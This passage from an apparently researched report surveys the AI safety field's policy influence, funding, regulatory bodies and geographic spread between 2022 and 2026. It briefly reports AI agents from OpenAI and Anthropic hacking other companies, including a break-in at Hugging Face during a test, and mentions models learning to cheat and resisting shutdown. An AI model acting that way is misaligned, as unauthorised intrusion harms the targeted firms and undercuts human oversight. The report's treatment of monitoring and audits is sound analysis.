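The Politico article that made Horizon briefly famous reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for AI companies, had a fellow in his office who had come straight from OpenAI.

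Critics made two complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from problems that existing systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and the funder's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president.

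Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship doesn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on AI risk or send fellows to chosen offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the funder had no active role in selecting, training or placing them. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. The senators' offices that commented said senators and their senior staff made the decisions. Federal law has let nonprofits pay for such fellows since 1970.

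One document weakens Horizon's reply. Politico found that in August 2022, before Horizon was fully independent, Open Philanthropy had said it would consider applicants "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy promised ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Selecting people interested in catastrophe is different from requiring a belief in it, but fellows recruited that way would probably worry more than most people about extreme risks.

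Other parts of the criticism went too far. Days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", though Politico had learned of many of the placements from Horizon's own website. But Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

The two sides also disagreed about who would benefit from licensing. Raji argued that only a few large companies could cope with it, so it would protect them from competitors. Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden large companies and spare smaller ones. Both could be right, because a small firm might gain from the exemption until it tried to build a frontier model. The companies also disagreed. OpenAI's Sam Altman had supported licensing, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it.

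Stretton's rule would be hard to apply to Horizon without ending much of the program. Horizon's funders care about nearly every AI question that Congress considers, so a fellow who knows about AI would have to work on something else. Zwetsloot said he would prefer permanent government experts and hoped programs like his would one day be unnecessary. Until Congress pays for those experts, congressional offices will keep taking advice from people paid by others, including company lobbyists.

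Later criticism focused on export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner found two Horizon fellows who had worked on the controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, whose office had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. A source close to Horizon said fellows disagreed about both export controls and effective altruism.

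### Research, advocacy and campaign money

CSET and RAND mainly do research. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity in 2023, and another $2.5 million in 2025. It also funds the Center for a New American Security, whose researcher Paul Scharre has argued for licensing advanced AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is more specialized. Its work inspired how *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a guide from the European think tank CFG, classified what government testing bodies do.

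Advocacy groups try to get specific rules passed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies for AI safeguards. Encode, which began as a student movement, gave organizational support to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development.

AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that in April another advocate, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official, advised a House subcommittee alongside company executives and academics. He warned that the country could lose its lead in AI if Congress failed to act on national security. Eli Crane, a Republican at the meeting, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". In 2019, Open Philanthropy thought officials overrated concerns about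 competition, but both parties are probably more receptive to Beall's emphasis on it than they would be to a lecture on alignment.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that pressed Congress for binding safety rules, ran short of money and closed in 2025.

Campaign spending is newer and involves much more money. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched one called Leading the Future, which favors a single national approach to regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. AI safety advocates responded with Public First, which Carson helped start.

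| Group | Aim | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light, national regulation | $125 million raised in late 2025, by its own count | HR NEWS |
| Public First | Stricter oversight | $50 million goal, including $20 million from Anthropic | Los Angeles Times |
| Meta's political committees | Influence on state elections | $65 million planned | Los Angeles Times |

The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes the tactics that Leading the Future took from the cryptocurrency industry. The group's advertisements discuss jobs or immigration and may not mention AI. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that the group spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, when he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress.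 The group also endorsed Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI.

The spending slowed before the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis of federal records by The Intercept, which found that the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The Intercept attributes the slowdown to public dislike of data centers and of AI itself. One candidate the industry spent money to defeat did lose, though that doesn't prove the advertisements caused the loss.

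This is hard to describe as a contest between safety groups and industry, because Anthropic, which sells frontier models, is paying for a large part of the campaign to regulate them. Public First depends on Anthropic's $20 million. Anthropic may sincerely want the rules, and it may also expect to cope with them better than its competitors would.

### The government's own testers

The federal government created its AI testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2023, the same year as Britain. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute announced its leaders in February 2024, and within 74 days had hired Paul Christiano, the founder of Berkeley's Alignment Research Center, as head of AI safety. Like its British counterpart, it planned to test models before and after release, but it also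 had NIST's long experience of writing standards that companies use.

The institute also set up a consortium of more than 200 outside members. NIST published statements from METR, Apollo Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for a New American Security, as well as from Adobe, BP and a company that provides mental health care for children. Membership gave safety groups a way to contribute to technical standards, but because the consortium was so large, belonging to it is weak evidence that any of them shaped the results.

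CFG put the institute's budget at $10 million for 2024/25, far below AISI's. An opinion column in Mint gave the same figure in 2026, but it may have repeated the old one. If each employee cost $250,000, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and no computing power. Congress decides NIST's funding each year, so the institute could not plan as far ahead as AISI.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department presented the change as a turn toward innovation and away from regulation, though the center would still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name four months earlier.

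### The September accord

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Lawmakers who had shown little interest in AI safety then wanted to talk about it. Nate Soares of MIRI told New York magazine's Intelligencer that he had arranged to meet one representative in Washington and that about six turned up "frantically asking a bunch of questions". The blog post *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes his account as a sign that politicians were listening. It cites no other witness to the meeting, and Soares has an obvious interest in appearing influential.

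On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the accord voluntary.

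Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and tries to stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor from outside the company checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the auditor's reports.

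Safety groups had asked for much more. Alstott, Matheny and Scharre had wanted licenses, which a government can refuse. *Pacing the Frontier* had called for a slowdown. Team Human, a new campaign described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), wants an international agreement to slow AI. The accord includes none of these, and Trump continued to support rapid development.

The groups did better on outside scrutiny. The six companies accepted in principle that they should not be the only judges of their own safeguards, and that auditors should report to board members who can demand fixes. But there is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. If a company gives its auditor only black-box access, the audit will have the weaknesses that Casper, Ezell and colleagues described in 2024. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later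 become law.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official at CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investment, explains why the accord is legally weak. The official's team at CFIUS negotiated agreements that had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers, so nobody can prove that a company has broken its word. They firmly promise that they "will" do something only when it comes to the meetings. The official compares the accord to the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023, which were more detailed.

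It is unclear how much of even this modest result the safety groups caused. Encode helped with the employees' letter, and the accord followed two months later. But the Hugging Face attack had also frightened politicians, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies. After that, any White House might have wanted a signed document from the AI companies.

Opponents give the groups far more credit. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the conservative student publication The Stanford Review, alleges a "premeditated effort" to use the attack to win support for a slowdown. The shared funders, former employers and political donations it documents show that many of the people knew one another, but not that anyone planned the campaign in advance. By the article's dates, Representative Ted Lieu introduced his AI Kill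 Switch Act five days before the employees' letter appeared, so the letter cannot have prompted his bill.

The president's adviser David Sacks has similarly accused effective altruist organizations of being part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) also quotes a White House memo that accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". The groups need donors and their enemies need someone to blame, so both have reasons to exaggerate the movement's power. The outcome in September suggests its influence is more limited, because the White House adopted the idea of outside audits but not the slowdown or the licenses, and was soon attacking the people who had asked for them.

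## What has grown in smaller centers, and should there be more of them?

Washington attracted AI safety groups because the government is there, and Brussels has begun to attract them since the European Union passed a law on AI. Other small centers grew for different reasons. Cambridge, England, had a university willing to house research on catastrophic risks, and Montreal had one of the world's best-known AI scientists. In Singapore, someone from abroad set up a group in early 2025 that now employs about ten people.

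### Cambridge, England

The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded FLI, started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University in 2012. Its first postdocs arrived three years later, according to CSER's *About us*. The undated page gives the full-time team as fourteen, but the team also studies biological and environmental risks, so fewer than fourteen are AI safety researchers.

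A second institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), opened in October 2016 to concentrate on AI. According to Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, its core funding is £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. If the ten years began with the opening, that money runs out in October 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator, directs a program shared by CSER and CFI on the risks and governance of advanced AI. According to CSaP's profile, *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, he leads several projects that build cooperation with research leaders in China and elsewhere.

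CSER has also begun to teach, which FHI's researchers did not have to do. Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, reports that about 30 students from 14 countries finished its first one-year master's course in July 2026, and that its first doctoral students will start in the fall of 2027. The course covers many kinds of global risk, and its graduates are going into fields such as finance, the civil service and think tanks, so few may end up in AI safety. But the course could help keep CSER open, since a university has more reason to tolerate an institute that brings in students.

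People who want to do technical work can start at Meridian, a shared office in central Cambridge that used to be Effective Altruism Cambridge. In *Introducing Meridian, Cambridge’s hub for impact-driven projects and people*, Meridian (2024) reported that it had more than 100 members and 30 standing desks, with no charge to members because Open Philanthropy was paying. It hosted the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which is a network of students and professionals, as well as the ERA fellowship and a biosecurity group. According to its 2025 job advertisement, *Director of Finance & Operations*, Meridian managed about £4 million from government bodies, research councils and philanthropists.

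One technical employer has already come out of that office. Puria Radmard, a doctoral student in neuroscience, and Cameron Tice, who had just finished a master's degree, founded Geodesic Research in July 2025, and Meridian handled its money until it was ready to become a separate organization. Developers usually correct a model's behavior after it has learned from a huge body of text. Geodesic changes that text so that the model already tends to behave well before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards it for completing long tasks and may also teach it to cheat. Geodesic reported that changing the text improved models' behavior even after the usual later training, but warned that this might not hold for larger models. It had three researchers then, and has since announced two more and advertised for another four, with a grant from Coefficient Giving that still needed final paperwork.

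### Montreal

Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, a large AI research institute in Montreal, and teaches at the University of Montreal. ChatGPT alarmed him in early 2023, and he was the lead signatory of FLI's open letter calling for a pause, but the companies carried on. In the spring of 2024 he began work on a different kind of AI system, and in June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* reports that LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, and that its backers included FLI and Tallinn.

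LawZero, in Montreal, had roughly 40 staff in July 2026 (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*), about as many as Google DeepMind's AGI safety team had when last counted. It hopes to have 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually, but this depends on money it is still trying to raise. In February the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*), but five months later LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, was still seeking federal support for staff and computing power.

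Bengio calls the system Scientist AI. Commercial chatbots imitate people, and critics say companies design them this way to keep users engaged. LawZero wants to build a model that learns from statements marked as true or false, and predicts and explains without having goals of its own. Such a model should have no reason to flatter its user or resist being switched off. LawZero plans to use it first as a guardrail on other companies' models, and may later offer it as an alternative to them. By July 2026 LawZero had not settled on a product, so it is too early to say whether the design works as well as Bengio hopes.

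LawZero occupies the second floor of Mila's headquarters in Montreal, and Mila also houses David Krueger's AI safety group, formerly at Cambridge University. Montreal therefore has full-time AI safety employers, some of them in the same building, but *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists it among the cities without a hub because the essay counts only shared offices that exist specifically to help AI safety grow in a city. A doctorate is probably the usual way for a newcomer to enter the field in Montreal.

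### Brussels

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, set up its AI Office in January 2024 to oversee the EU's new AI Act. That May it said the office would start work in June with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Hiring took much longer. About half a year before the rules for the most advanced models took effect, Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted only around 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the act, and wanted more than 200. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* later put the total at more than 125, with another 35 hires planned.

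The European Commission's AI Office finally passed 140 staff in 2026. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*, Pisonero Hernández cites a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, who said that over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit. Most of those, she said, had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The rest of the office includes lawyers, economists and people who promote European AI, so the safety unit's staff count is the better number to compare with other centers.

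AISI in London has more than twice as many technical staff as the EU's AI Office in Brussels, but it has to ask companies for access to their models. Virkkunen said that from August 2026 companies would have to answer the AI Office's requests for information and, where necessary, let it examine their models. The Commission can also impose sanctions. These powers are a strong reason for a safety researcher to consider Brussels, since a private nonprofit in Berkeley can't have them, however talented its staff.

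Brussels is not yet a center like London or Berkeley, since the AI Office has drawn on people who gained their experience elsewhere. The first member of its safety unit, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and RAND.

### Singapore

Singapore's main safety group, the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), began by running a local community. In December 2025 it had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. By the fall of 2026 it had ten staff and planned to reach 20, according to its job advertisement, *Head of Operations*. The advertised job could be done remotely, so some of the ten may not live in Singapore.

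SASH now wants to help researchers from China and the West work together. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open* describes its first residential fellowship, which runs from September to December 2026 with mentors from Oxford and from Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China. Fellows get S$5,000 a month, free housing and travel, and up to US$30,000 of computing power per project.

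In Singapore, a public research center and the country's media and technology regulator together act as the national AI safety institute. In July 2026, the Berkeley nonprofit FAR.AI announced its first office abroad, in Singapore. *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* says it had already worked with the country's Cyber Security Agency on making AI agents secure. Someone looking for a safety job in Singapore can now apply to at least two nonprofits that had no office there at the start of 2025.

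### Who would gain from another center?

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* names Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver and Atlanta as other cities with many technical workers but no shared office for AI safety. Much of its case concerns mid-career people who can't easily move. Montreal supports this. Ramadori had run a local building-management software company, and his vice-president, Catherine Saine, had worked at Mila, so both took safety jobs without leaving the city. But LawZero's money, rather than a shared office, made this possible.

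Working in the other small centers often requires moving, too. Geodesic Research tells applicants that it strongly prefers staff to work in Cambridge, and SASH's fellows have to spend nearly three months in Singapore. Neither is much help to someone who can't easily move, such as a parent with a mortgage in Atlanta. These centers may be more useful to people who could move but can't get into an established center because they lack the money or hold a passport that makes visas hard to get.

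The essay also argues that founders need colleagues nearby, and Geodesic is a good example. Its founders met two of their recruits through the ERA fellowship and a third through a talk that the Cambridge AI Safety Hub hosted. Still, Geodesic is one success, and knowing how often this happens would require a count of the people who used Meridian's desks and started nothing.

The third argument is that more places would mean less groupthink, and the essay says British and Bay Area priorities already differ. LawZero is pursuing an unusual idea, but Bengio was so famous that he could have raised money for it in almost any city. Moving away from Berkeley also doesn't free a group from the same small circle of funders and companies. Tallinn co-founded CSER and FLI, and both he and FLI backed LawZero. Geodesic has relied on Coefficient Giving, takes advice from researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind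 and Anthropic, and chooses projects that those companies might adopt. This makes sense, because its work is useless unless a developer uses its methods to train a model, but choosing projects this way gives the companies' researchers considerable influence over what a Cambridge nonprofit studies.

### What would it cost?

The essay's first objection to its own proposal is that the few people who can set up a center well have other valuable things to do. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, by the founder of a similar group in Lisbon, proposes a way to use them more efficiently. An experienced founder would spend three to six months in a city such as Seoul or Jakarta, help a local person start a center, and then move on to the next city while advising remotely. The local person would own the project from the beginning.

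Such founders are hard to find, according to the proposal itself, and capable locals may later leave for London or San Francisco. The worry about departures is realistic, as Meridian's former head now works at Constellation in Berkeley. One reader replied that a new center depends on local knowledge and contacts, and that experienced organizers could give the same help by expanding the advice they already offer. SASH's history partly supports both sides, because its founder came from abroad but needed a local contact to get started.

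A second objection is that a local community struggles to grow without an office, while nobody wants to rent an office for a community that doesn't exist. Most of the cities here avoided the problem because something else had already brought people together. Meridian grew out of an existing effective altruist group, and LawZero moved into Mila's building. Before committing to a space in Harvard Square with 36 dedicated desks, Boston's organizers asked who would use it in *Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?*

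Lisbon's founder reports the opposite experience, with many interested people appearing only after the group existed. That is encouraging, but the group was still preparing its first course, and being interested in a course is far from working in the field full time. An existing community may not be enough either. According to the same proposal, Japan has people interested in AI safety, but they have never managed to build a lasting center.

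The third objection, expense, seems weaker. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub operating costs* records a grant of £164,884, or about $210,000, for events, programs, salaries and other costs. By comparison, Geodesic asked for $450,000 to pay three researchers and one operations manager for six months. Helping newcomers meet employers is fairly cheap in a city that already has some, but creating employers where there are none could cost closer to LawZero's $30 million.

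The last objection is that a new center may draw people away from an established one, and these cases can't settle it. The loss probably matters least in Brussels, where officials can enforce a law that nobody in California can, and in Singapore, if Chinese researchers can work there more easily than in the United States. Geodesic has a harder choice, because it could do much the same research in San Francisco, closer to the companies it wants to persuade. It acknowledges that working outside those companies is a "genuine challenge", but it stays independent so that it can publish all the details of its work. It could also do that in Berkeley.

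## Has the concentration in the Bay Area been reversed?

Far more people work on AI safety outside the Bay Area than did in 2022. The Bay Area still has more technical safety researchers than anywhere else, and its share of the whole field, including policy work, may have fallen only a little. It still attracts experienced people from other centers, though some move the other way. The growth outside the Bay Area is much more certain than the other findings. Nobody keeps a register of AI safety workers, so the evidence on share and movement comes mostly from one person's list of organizations, a few job boards and moves that people happen to announce.

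### Counting the field

In 2022 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked on AI safety, 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as governance and advocacy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the total at about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. These figures are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time workers count as one.

McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, to find organizations, then used their websites to estimate how many people worked at each. If an organization worked on other things besides AI safety, he guessed what fraction of its staff worked on safety. Ryan Kidd of MATS also gave him data.

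A researcher at CHAI in Berkeley objected that this method counts people at AI safety organizations rather than people who work on AI safety. It misses academics who study the subject in ordinary computer science departments, and probably many researchers at Chinese institutes. McAleese gave CHAI itself 10 FTEs, but the researcher would have said 18. Someone at CFI in Cambridge thought its figure of 25 FTEs was too high, because only perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of advanced AI. The CHAI researcher expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, and McAleese accepted that he had measured the staff of safety organizations.

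The field also grew less than a rise from 400 to 1,100 suggests, because McAleese found organizations in 2025 that he had missed in 2022. His later data imply that technical staff grew by about 21% a year and other staff by about 30%. Working backward from 2025 at those rates gives roughly 340 technical and 230 other FTEs in 2022, or 570 in all, which would mean that the field about doubled in three years rather than nearly tripled.

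In the spring of 2026, MATS paid a contractor for a more thorough count, which he describes in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). Over several weeks he tried to find every organization working on AI safety and work out its headcount and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. He left the totals for MATS to publish, and the notes have no breakdown by city.

The notes are useful mainly for the problems they describe. One funder was listed in a senior position at four organizations, so adding up staff lists would have counted him four times. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages expenses for 26 research groups, some of them unrelated to AI. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, spends perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort on AI risk, and the contractor wasn't sure how to count its staff. The count also left out the contractor, who had spent weeks working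 on AI safety for MATS.

Despite these problems, the number of people doing this work outside the Bay Area has almost certainly grown. AISI, LawZero and the EU's AI Office did not exist at the start of 2023. By 2026, AISI's technical staff, the AI Office's safety unit and LawZero had around 180 people in total, a few of them in San Francisco. That is more than half of McAleese's original estimate of the number of technical researchers worldwide in 2022. DeepMind's safety team and the Washington policy groups also grew.

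This growth also makes it possible for employers to spread across more cities. *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?*, an essay from around the start of 2023, argued that a field of 300 alignment researchers could not support organizations in more than a few major cities.

### The Bay Area's share of the staff

McAleese didn't record locations, but most of the larger organizations have an obvious main city. A rough geographic split is therefore possible for the organizations to which he gave at least 15 FTEs in the first version of his 2025 list, if all of each one's staff are counted in its main city. Anthropic's 40 technical FTEs then count toward the Bay Area and Google DeepMind's 30 toward London, although both companies employ people in both places. Epoch AI, PauseAI and The Future Society are left out because they are too spread out to assign to one city, and Apart Research is left out because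 McAleese listed it twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40.

| Type of work | Bay Area | London | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 203 FTEs (64%) | 99 FTEs (31%) | 15 FTEs (5%) |
| Governance, policy and advocacy | 31 FTEs (14%) | 80 FTEs (36%) | 110 FTEs (50%) |

The European AI Office in Brussels has 50 of the 110 policy FTEs elsewhere. The first version of the list left out RAND and Horizon, so it undercounts Washington.

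Smaller technical groups are more scattered. Many are university laboratories in cities such as Boston, Pittsburgh, Madison and Beijing. Counting them lowers the Bay Area's share of technical work to roughly half, while its share of policy work stays at about 15%.

A fuller count of company researchers could push the Bay Area's technical share back up. McAleese put the technical safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta at a total of 90 FTEs, which looks low. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough count of safety staff at AI companies and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight, but a large airliner holds a few hundred people. If McAleese missed 200 company researchers and all of them worked in the Bay Area, its share of technical work would be more than 60%. However, he put AISI at 50 technical FTEs, and by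 2026 the institute had at least twice that many staff.

Although these figures describe a single year, they can show how the Bay Area's share of the field could have fallen without anyone leaving. Suppose it had half the technical staff and 15% of the policy staff in both 2022 and 2025. With McAleese's original estimates for 2022, its share of the whole field would have dropped from 41% to 34%, because policy work grew faster. With the larger 2022 figures that his later growth rates imply, it would have dropped from 36% to 34%. A good part of the apparent shift away from the Bay Area may therefore come from McAleese's low original count of policy staff for 2022.

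### What job advertisements add

Job boards are the other possible source, because they record locations. The careers charity 80,000 Hours runs a board of jobs it thinks could help with the world's most serious problems. In *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a discussion under way in March 2023, someone counted its AI safety and policy jobs by city. Of 112 listings, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 were in London and 35 were elsewhere or remote.

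The closest match for 2026 is *Jobs*, a listings page for AI safety careers. It groups jobs by skill and experience much as the 80,000 Hours board does, so the two may share some data. From 20 February to 6 March 2026 it listed about 53 jobs, fellowships and training places on AI risk, excluding calls for funding and jobs on other subjects. A few cases were borderline. Three Anthropic jobs were open to people in either the Bay Area or another American city, and these count here as Bay Area jobs.

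| Location | March 2023 | February to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | 61 (54%) | 20 (38%) |
| London | 16 (14%) | 7 (13%) |
| Elsewhere or remote | 35 (31%) | 26 (49%) |

The Bay Area's share of vacancies fell by about 17 percentage points, but London's hardly changed. The gains went to remote jobs and to many other places, including Washington, Montreal, Chicago, Zurich, Paris and several German universities. This fits McAleese's list, in which London is well behind the Bay Area in technical work, and policy jobs are spread over several capitals.

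The evidence for this fall is not very strong, though. Even if both sets of listings were random samples, the true fall could be anywhere from about 1 to 33 percentage points, and they are not random, because employers often advertise several jobs at once. Seven of the 20 Bay Area jobs in 2026 came from the Center for AI Safety, which was hiring a communications team. Without those seven, the Bay Area's share would be 28%. Similar hiring by one company could have inflated the 2023 figure, and the comparison also uses two different websites.

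More fundamentally, vacancies measure hiring, while a city's share of the field depends on how many people already work there. Suppose one office has 100 staff who stay five years on average, and another has 40 who stay one. The smaller office will advertise 40 jobs a year and the larger only 20. New organizations also advertise a lot because they have to fill every position at once. AISI posted 215 jobs on the 80,000 Hours board between March 2023 and March 2026, about twice its current number of technical staff. Some of those were policy jobs, and it may have advertised others more than once.

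Job boards also miss many jobs. In *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), 80,000 Hours warned that it lists only the jobs it thinks useful for reducing the largest risks, that it may overlook jobs outside the nonprofit world, and that employers often fill senior posts without advertising. It had also become better at finding jobs. Its AI listings rose from an average of 63 a month in 2023 to 105 in 2024. At the 2024 rate, a 38% share would mean about 40 new Bay Area jobs a month, compared with 34 in 2023. Bay Area employers could therefore have hired more people every year while the region's share of advertisements fell.

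The Bay Area probably has a somewhat smaller share of the whole field than it had in 2022, mainly because governments and policy groups have hired so many people elsewhere, but this is a low-confidence estimate. There is no good evidence that its share of technical research has fallen, and it has at least three times as many technical researchers as Boston and Montreal combined. Only London's count is close enough to the Bay Area's that a counting error could change which has more.

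### Where the fellows go afterward

The alumni of a large fellowship could show whether newcomers still end up in Berkeley. MATS alumni are the most suitable group, because several hundred of them spent months in Berkeley or London and then had to choose where to live. MATS (2024) surveyed alumni of its first four programs in early to mid-2024, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, but MATS did not publish which cities they lived in.

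Some answers describe people who moved or returned to Britain. One was a first-year graduate student at Oxford, and another had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London with an idea from the program. A third had joined LISA through MATS and met many other researchers there. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research in London would not exist without MATS. A program that brings people to Berkeley can evidently also give some of them the contacts to start something back home.

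Other answers suggest why people stay. One alumnus valued the sense of community and doubted they could have refined the same ideas outside Berkeley. Another was about to pause a doctorate and join Anthropic. The 29% who worked independently could in principle have lived anywhere, but independent research is lonely, and several alumni said their contacts from the program kept them going.

A larger survey in the third quarter of 2025 asked 123 respondents where they were working. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the results, warns that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni. That could bias the results toward the Bay Area if the best-known employers are there, but it might not favor any location if success gives people more choice about where to work. MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, sought someone to build "a reliable pipeline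 of fellow outcome data", which suggests that MATS did not already have such data.

There is no reliable table of MATS alumni by city, and the Boston groups don't publish one either. Measuring the Bay Area's pull would require recording where each fellow lived before the program, where they trained, and where they lived two years later. The last location is of little use alone, because someone working in Berkeley may have grown up in Oakland rather than moved there from a city like Warsaw.

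MATS now makes it easier to move to the Bay Area. Its fellowship from September to December 2026 runs in Berkeley and London, and it offers immigration support for the Berkeley office. A British citizen can get help moving from London to Berkeley, while an American who wants to train in London may have to arrange the visa alone.

### Geoffrey Irving goes back

The most prominent move of 2026 was Geoffrey Irving's, from London to Berkeley. Irving had worked at OpenAI and then at DeepMind, which he left in December 2023 to join AISI. He started there the following April as a research director and later became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* he called it his favorite job so far, but announced that he was moving back to the Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit to work on alignment. He planned to keep advising AISI.

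A move for family reasons is, by itself, weak evidence of Berkeley's appeal as a place to do research, and Irving also used the announcement to recruit for AISI and urge experienced people to apply for his old job. Resolution, the organization he built next, is stronger evidence. He and his colleagues first called it Sequent, and it has a large office in Berkeley. Its founding team includes Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's alignment team, and four people from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. Clark (2026) described it in *Import AI 461* in June as AISI's alignment researchers and Timaeus joining forces.

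Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 FTEs within two years and to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. Even the lower sum is more than AISI's budget for 2025/26. Resolution wants experienced researchers and does not plan to train people who still need a lot of mentoring. Its founders admit that experienced researchers are scarce and that recruiting them may worsen the shortage for other organizations. If Resolution succeeds, London organizations could spend years training newcomers and then lose some of the best to its Berkeley office.

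Its reasons for gathering people together resemble those a member of the LessWrong team gave in the 2023 discussion of jobs outside London and San Francisco, when defending employers who expected people to relocate. The three people on the LessWrong team might have lost only 30% to 40% of their performance by working remotely if they had been building ordinary software features. But they spent much of their time deciding what to work on, which was far harder to do remotely. Irving and his co-founders argue that science moves fastest when very good researchers talk regularly in the same building. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months, they may have time for just a few exchanges before someone builds superintelligence.

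However, Resolution doesn't apply its own argument strictly. It also employs researchers who work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere, so some former AISI staff may join without moving. Its founders don't say how many. A count that assigns an employer's whole staff to its head office would place those who stay in London in Berkeley, which is one more reason to be careful with such counts.

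### Moves in other directions

Senior people have also left American employers for London, including Jade Leung, who went from OpenAI to AISI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell left Berkeley for MIT, and David Krueger's group moved from Cambridge, England, to Montreal.

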